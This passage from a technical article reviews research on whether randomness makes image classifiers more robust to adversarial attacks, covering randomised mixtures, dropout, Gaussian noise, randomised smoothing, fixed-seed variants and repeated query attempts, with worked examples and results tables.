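| 10 | 55.48% | 42.53% | 82.70% |
| 25 | 62.45% | 75.73% | 96.97% |
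| 50 | 72.20% | 70.13% | 92.79% |
| 100 | 74.07% | 73.24% | 83.69% |

With enough averaging, the attack succeeds on about three-quarters of the images. The table shows that extra queries help the attacker far more when they are used for averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues see evidence of "genuine robustness" in another test, where raising the query limit from 5,000 to 10,000 added only about two percentage points to the success rate, but the attacker in that test did not average.

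The defence mainly increases the number of queries an attack needs. Without it, successful Square attacks took 115 queries on average. With the wide range of factors and k = 100, they took about 2,040, or 18 times as many. These figures leave out failed attacks, so they can mislead. With the wide range but no averaging, successful attacks took only 92 queries, presumably because they succeeded only on the easiest images.

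An attacker may be able to get around the defence with fewer queries than averaging needs by dividing one gap between logits by another. The random factor multiplies every logit equally, so it cancels in this ratio. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 have gaps of 2 and 4 below the largest. A factor of 7 turns the gaps into 14 and 28, but the ratio is still 0.5. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the second class's logit equals the first's. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled logits and knows how the defence works, but the only adaptive attack they report against it is averaging.

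The defence also makes confidence scores less reliable for honest users. On the CIFAR-10 network, the average calibration error rose from 0.027 to 0.040 with the narrow range and to 0.045 with the wide one. Because the method never changes the label, it doesn't protect against attacks that use labels alone. Those attacks typically need thousands of queries, whereas the best score-based attacks on an undefended network need dozens.

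## Whether randomness itself adds robustness

Random inference can make attacks harder in two ways. An attacker has to fool many sub-networks instead of one, and can't know which one will be used. A fixed classifier can get the first benefit by averaging over many masks, but it can't be unpredictable. The case for random inference therefore depends on how much robustness unpredictability adds by itself.

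### When a random mixture beats its members

Suppose classifiers A and B both recognise a photograph of a cat. A misclassifies it if an attacker brightens the picture slightly, and B misclassifies it if the attacker darkens it. An even mixture picks A or B with equal probability each time it runs.

| Classifier | Error rate if brightened | Error rate if darkened | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 100% |
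| B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Even mixture | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An attacker can always fool either classifier alone, but can fool the mixture only half the time. The general rule is

max_δ E_h[error(h, x + δ)] ≤ E_h[max_δ error(h, x + δ)],

where x is the input, h is a classifier drawn from the mixture, and δ is any change the attacker may make. On the left, the attacker has to choose one change before the draw. On the right, the attacker sees which classifier was drawn and picks the best change for it.

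Adversarial risk is the worst-case error rate over all inputs. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that a mixture's adversarial risk is at most the average adversarial risk of its members, and they calculated the exact difference. It is the average over inputs of a gap, defined as the share of the mixture that the attacker could fool one classifier at a time minus the largest share that a single change can fool at once. For the cat, this gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In another of their examples, no classifier with a straight boundary has an adversarial risk below 1/3, but an even mixture of two such classifiers has a risk of 1/4. The difference of 1/12 comes from a single input that makes up 1/6 of the data and has a gap of 1/2.

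A mixture can still be less robust than its best member. If A has a risk of 30% and B a risk of 50%, the average is 40%, so an even mixture beats A only if the average gap is more than 10 points. If the same changes fool both classifiers, the gap is zero and adding B raises the risk from 30% to 40%. Dropout probably has this problem because its sub-networks share their weights, and this may explain why random switching did better in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

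Averaging the members' outputs can be less robust than drawing one member at random. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a random mixture is never less robust than its worst member. They also constructed a case in which a fixed average of two classifiers is less robust than either.

### An attacker who pays for each change

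Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued that a mixture of classifiers can beat any fixed classifier when there are two classes. Their proof mixes the fixed classifier with a second one that is the best response to attacks on the first. It assumes that the attacker gains 1 for fooling the classifier and loses λ for every image changed.

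Suppose λ = 0.3. The attacker gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 by fooling a fixed classifier. If the mixture uses the original classifier 80% of the time, the attacker gains 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 from a change that fools only that classifier. A change that fools only the second classifier yields 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the attacker has no reason to exploit the new weaknesses that the second classifier adds.

The theorem requires the original classifier's share to be greater than both λ and 1 − λ. As λ approaches zero, that share must approach 100%, and at zero no mixture qualifies. The result therefore does not cover an attacker who faces no penalty, which is what most robustness tests assume. The claim that a mixture beats every fixed classifier also fails when one class is more likely for every possible input. The best classifier then always predicts that class, no attack can change its answer, and the second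 classifier is identical to it.

Pinot and colleagues also trained such a mixture on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, it kept 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. The 55% is almost certainly too high. The mixture uses an adversarially trained network 80% of the time, and an attacker could target that network alone. If that network is as robust as the single one, the mixture's accuracy under this attack would be at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%. The reported attack must therefore have failed on some images where a better attack would have succeeded.

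PGD on a mixture can miss images that would fool a classifier, because the classifiers' slopes can cancel when averaged. Brightening the cat photograph raises A's loss and lowers B's, so the average slope may be close to zero even though brightening and darkening would each fool one classifier. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), an earlier paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag, calls an attack inconsistent if it can fail to find such a change when every classifier starts out correct, and notes that testing with inconsistent attacks overestimates robustness. In their 2023 paper, they write that existing methods for building random mixtures have proved more vulnerable than first claimed.

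### With two classes, a fixed vote can do as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, for any random classifier with two classes, some fixed classifier is at least as robust. If the classes are "cat" and "dog", the fixed classifier answers "cat" when the random one's probability of answering "cat" is above a set threshold.

The proof compares the random classifier with a fixed one whose threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker can raise the probability of the wrong answer to at most 0.3 for some image. Under attack, the random classifier then gets the image wrong 30% of the time, and the attacker can fool the fixed classifier for at most 30% of thresholds. The average risk over all thresholds is therefore no higher than the random classifier's risk, and the best threshold is at least as good as the average.

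In the cat example, the mixture still outputs "cat" half the time after either change, so a threshold of 0.4 gives the right answer in both cases. That threshold may cause more errors on pictures of the other class, but by the theorem, some threshold does at least as well overall.

The theorem doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues, because it assumes an attacker who can change inputs without penalty. If a change carries a penalty of 0.4 and success is worth 1, a 30% chance of success doesn't justify the change, but certain success against a fixed classifier does.

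The result also depends on which fixed classifiers are allowed. In one example by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, an attacker can fool each classifier in a family of straight-line classifiers on its own, but can almost never fool a random mixture of them all. But the example has only one input, so a classifier that always gave that input's correct label would do just as well. A random mixture of a few classifiers has no advantage over the best single one if, for any two classifiers in the family, the family also includes one that outputs "yes" when either does and one that outputs "yes" only when both do. Neural networks of a fixed size may not meet this condition.

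For a network with dropout, the fixed classifier in the theorem is a vote among all the sub-networks, with a threshold that need not be one half. This vote differs from the weight-scaled network, so the theorem does not show that ordinary dropout networks are as robust as random ones. The vote also takes many passes to estimate, while a random classifier needs only one, so randomness can save computation even where it adds no robustness.

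### More than two classes

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) showed that randomness can lower the best possible adversarial risk when there are three or more classes. The paper studied finite sets of inputs in which an attacker can turn two inputs from different classes into the same altered input, so no classifier is guaranteed to get both right.

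Suppose five inputs from five classes form a ring, and an attacker can shift any two neighbours to the same point. A fixed classifier assigns only one label to each shared point, so it can protect at most two of the five inputs, and its risk is at least 3/5. A random classifier can output each neighbour's label half the time at the shared point, which gives every input a 50% chance of being classified correctly and lowers the risk to 1/2.

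The advantage can be much larger. If an attacker can move any two inputs to the same point, but no three, a fixed classifier protects only one input. With ten classes, its risk is 90%, while the random classifier's is 50%. The gap approaches 50 points as the number of classes grows. This construction works when the limit applies to the total length of the change. It fails when each pixel has its own limit, and the gap can then approach 50 points only through patterns like the ring.

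These results matter only if an attacker can perturb inputs from different classes into the same input. Otherwise, some fixed classifier protects every input, and no random classifier can do better. At the common limit of 8/255 per pixel, two photographs can be made identical only if they differ by at most 16/255 at every pixel, which is rare for photographs of different things. Trained networks are also far from the best possible classifier, so the theory does not show whether randomness would make them more robust.

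### Guarantees from noise

Noise can also limit how much a small change to the input affects a network's output. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* studies networks with Gaussian or similar noise added at one layer. If an attack moves the activations at that layer by a distance Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the KL divergence between the output probabilities with and without the attack is at most ε = Δ²/(2σ²). The bound holds because the noisy activations with and without the attack have overlapping distributions, and later layers cannot make these easier to tell apart.

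From this, the paper derives a limit on the accuracy lost under attack:

1 − e^(−ε) · E[e^(−H)],

where H is the entropy of the network's answers, which is zero if the network always gives the same answer to an input and grows as its answers become more random. With Δ = σ and H = 0, the loss is at most 39 points. The theorem is correct but loose. Without any attack, ε is zero and the true loss is zero, but for a network that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the formula still allows a loss of 28 points. The overlap between the clouds gives a tighter limit of 2Φ(Δ/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. At Δ = σ, this is 38 points whatever the entropy.

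Ordinary dropout has no such guarantee. If an attack moves an activation from 2 to 2.1, dropout passes on either zero or the exact value, so the whole change reaches the next layer whenever dropout keeps the unit. Gaussian noise instead makes 2 and 2.1 harder to tell apart in every pass.

The paper's experiments are less convincing than its theory. With Gaussian noise of 0.32 on pixel values between −1 and 1, a CIFAR-10 network reached 87.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.6% under a PGD attack that averaged 80 gradients per step. An adversarially trained network reached 87.3% and 45.6%. But an undefended network kept 38.4% accuracy under the same attack. In the 2020 tests by Pinot and colleagues, a longer PGD attack with almost the same perturbation limit reduced an ordinary network to 0%. The 2019 paper also notes that averaging many more gradients would weaken its results.

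Randomised smoothing turns noise into a guarantee for a fixed classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f and define a new one, g, whose answer is the class that f names most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. If f names the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, g gives the same answer for every change shorter than

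R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues proved this by finding the classifier f that a given change harms most, which has a straight boundary at right angles to the change. Even for that classifier, a change of length d lowers the top class's probability only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example with two classes, a change of length 0.5 lowers it from 90% to 61%, so the vote stays the same. A change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, and the vote can flip. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

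On ImageNet, they chose the best noise level for each radius:

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small compared with the attacks in most other tests. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by 8/255 makes a change of length 12.

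The guarantee comes from averaging over the noise, so it holds even if the attacker knows f, σ and the whole procedure. The smoothed classifier g always gives the same answer to the same image. Cohen and colleagues sample random noisy copies only because nobody can compute the exact vote of a neural network, and their estimate has a small chance of error.

### Keeping the noise but fixing the seed

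Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, separated the effects of averaging and unpredictability. They made a fixed version of three random defences by resetting the random seed before every prediction, so that each input received the same noise every time. They then attacked the random and fixed versions on CIFAR-10 with PGD.

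For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust with about five or more noisy copies, far fewer than the 100 that the original defence used. The second defence adds noise to an image and then adjusts it in small steps to look more like the training images. Its fixed and random versions were almost equally robust, even with a single noisy copy.

The third defence, diffusion purification, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. It depended more on changing the noise:

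| Noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The same pattern every time | 67% |
| Two patterns in turn | 83% |
| New noise every time | 88% |

Alternating between three patterns gave as much robustness as drawing new noise every time. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from cleaning the image, since one fixed pattern keeps 76% of it. But a loss of 21 points is hard to reconcile with their broader claim that fixing the noise doesn't reduce robustness. Some of the difference may be due to a weak attack. An attacker who knew both patterns could average over them, so two known patterns should not be so much harder to attack than one. Alternating may have made PGD less effective without making many more images safe from a stronger attack.

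Fixing the seed also removes smoothing's guarantee, because the estimated vote is reliable only if the noise is independent of the image. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can choose an image to suit it. Knowing the noise made almost no difference in the experiment, though it might help a stronger attack more. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general theoretical method for removing randomness from such classifiers and their certification procedures while retaining their performance.

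A fixed defence is also easier to test. Lucas and colleagues took slices of one to six dimensions through the space around each image, tried every point on a grid, and compared the results with those of PGD in the same slices. On an undefended network, one PGD run found 92% of the vulnerable images and the grid search found 98%. On a network with a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in a layer, PGD found 63% and the grid search found 95%, an example of gradient masking. Testing a random defence this way would take many passes at each grid point, because a single wrong answer might be due to chance.

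### Averaging over shifted images

A more recent defence by Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, averages over a fixed list of changes instead of random ones. It needs no retraining and works as follows:

1. It shifts the image by every whole number of pixels up to d in each direction, which gives (2d + 1)² copies, or nine for d = 1.
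2. It runs each copy through the network as far as a chosen layer.
3. It shifts the resulting feature maps back so that they line up, averages them, and passes the average to the remaining layers.

The object in the picture produces similar features in every copy, so averaging preserves them. The attacker's change was tuned to one exact position, so its effects on the shifted copies should partly cancel. If those effects are unrelated, averaging N copies shrinks them by a factor of √N, or three for nine copies.

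Lao and colleagues applied this to an 18-layer residual network with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD rose from 46.37% to 55.17%, while accuracy on unaltered images barely changed (85.02% and 84.93%). When the attacker knew every shift and used the slopes from every pass, accuracy under attack was 52.39%. About two-thirds of the gain remained without any secrecy, which again suggests that averaging is the main source of robustness. The informed attack also took eight times as long. The informed attacks did not include the full AutoAttack, so a stronger attack might remove more of the gain.

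### One attempt or many

Randomness helps an attacker who can retry. A fixed classifier that gets an image right once will always get it right, so resubmitting the same image doesn't help. If a random classifier gets the image right with probability 0.9 on each attempt, the probability that it does so ten times in a row is 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, even if the attacker never changes the image.

Lucas and colleagues express this as p^N ≤ q, where p is the random classifier's chance of a correct answer, N is the number of attempts, and q is the fixed version's accuracy. They state the inequality for each input, but it holds only on average over inputs. Suppose p = 0.9 for each of ten images, and each image faces ten attempts. The fixed version always classifies about nine of the images correctly and always misclassifies the other. For that image, q is 0 and p^10 is 0.35, so the random version does better.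 Over all ten images, the fixed version withstands the attempts on about nine, and the random version on an average of 3.5.

To measure how repeated attempts affect accuracy, researchers classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the answers into votes. Randomised smoothing lost accuracy as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote, while the fixed version stayed level. Larger votes reduce the loss because their results vary less. With two classes and a 90% chance of classifying each copy correctly, a vote of five is right 99.1% of the time, and the chance of being right on all ten of ten attempts is 92%.

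Unpredictability helps more when the attacker has few attempts or loses a lot by failing. An attacker who has tested an image in advance needs only one attempt against a fixed network. If the best image fools a random classifier only 10% of the time, a system that locks the account after three failures limits the attacker's chance of success to 27%. With 50 attempts and no penalty, the chance would be 99.5%. At a 10% success rate, an attempt is worthwhile only if the attacker would gain more than nine times as much from a success as they would lose from a failure. The theorem of Pinot and colleagues relies on the same kind of deterrence.

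Randomness also helps when an attack has to work every time. An image that fools a random classifier half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of getting past ten separate checks, whereas an image that fools a fixed classifier gets past all ten. A spam filter is the opposite case, because a sender can try the same message from many accounts and needs it to get through only some of the time. There, a fixed vote over many noisy copies is safer if enough computing power is available.
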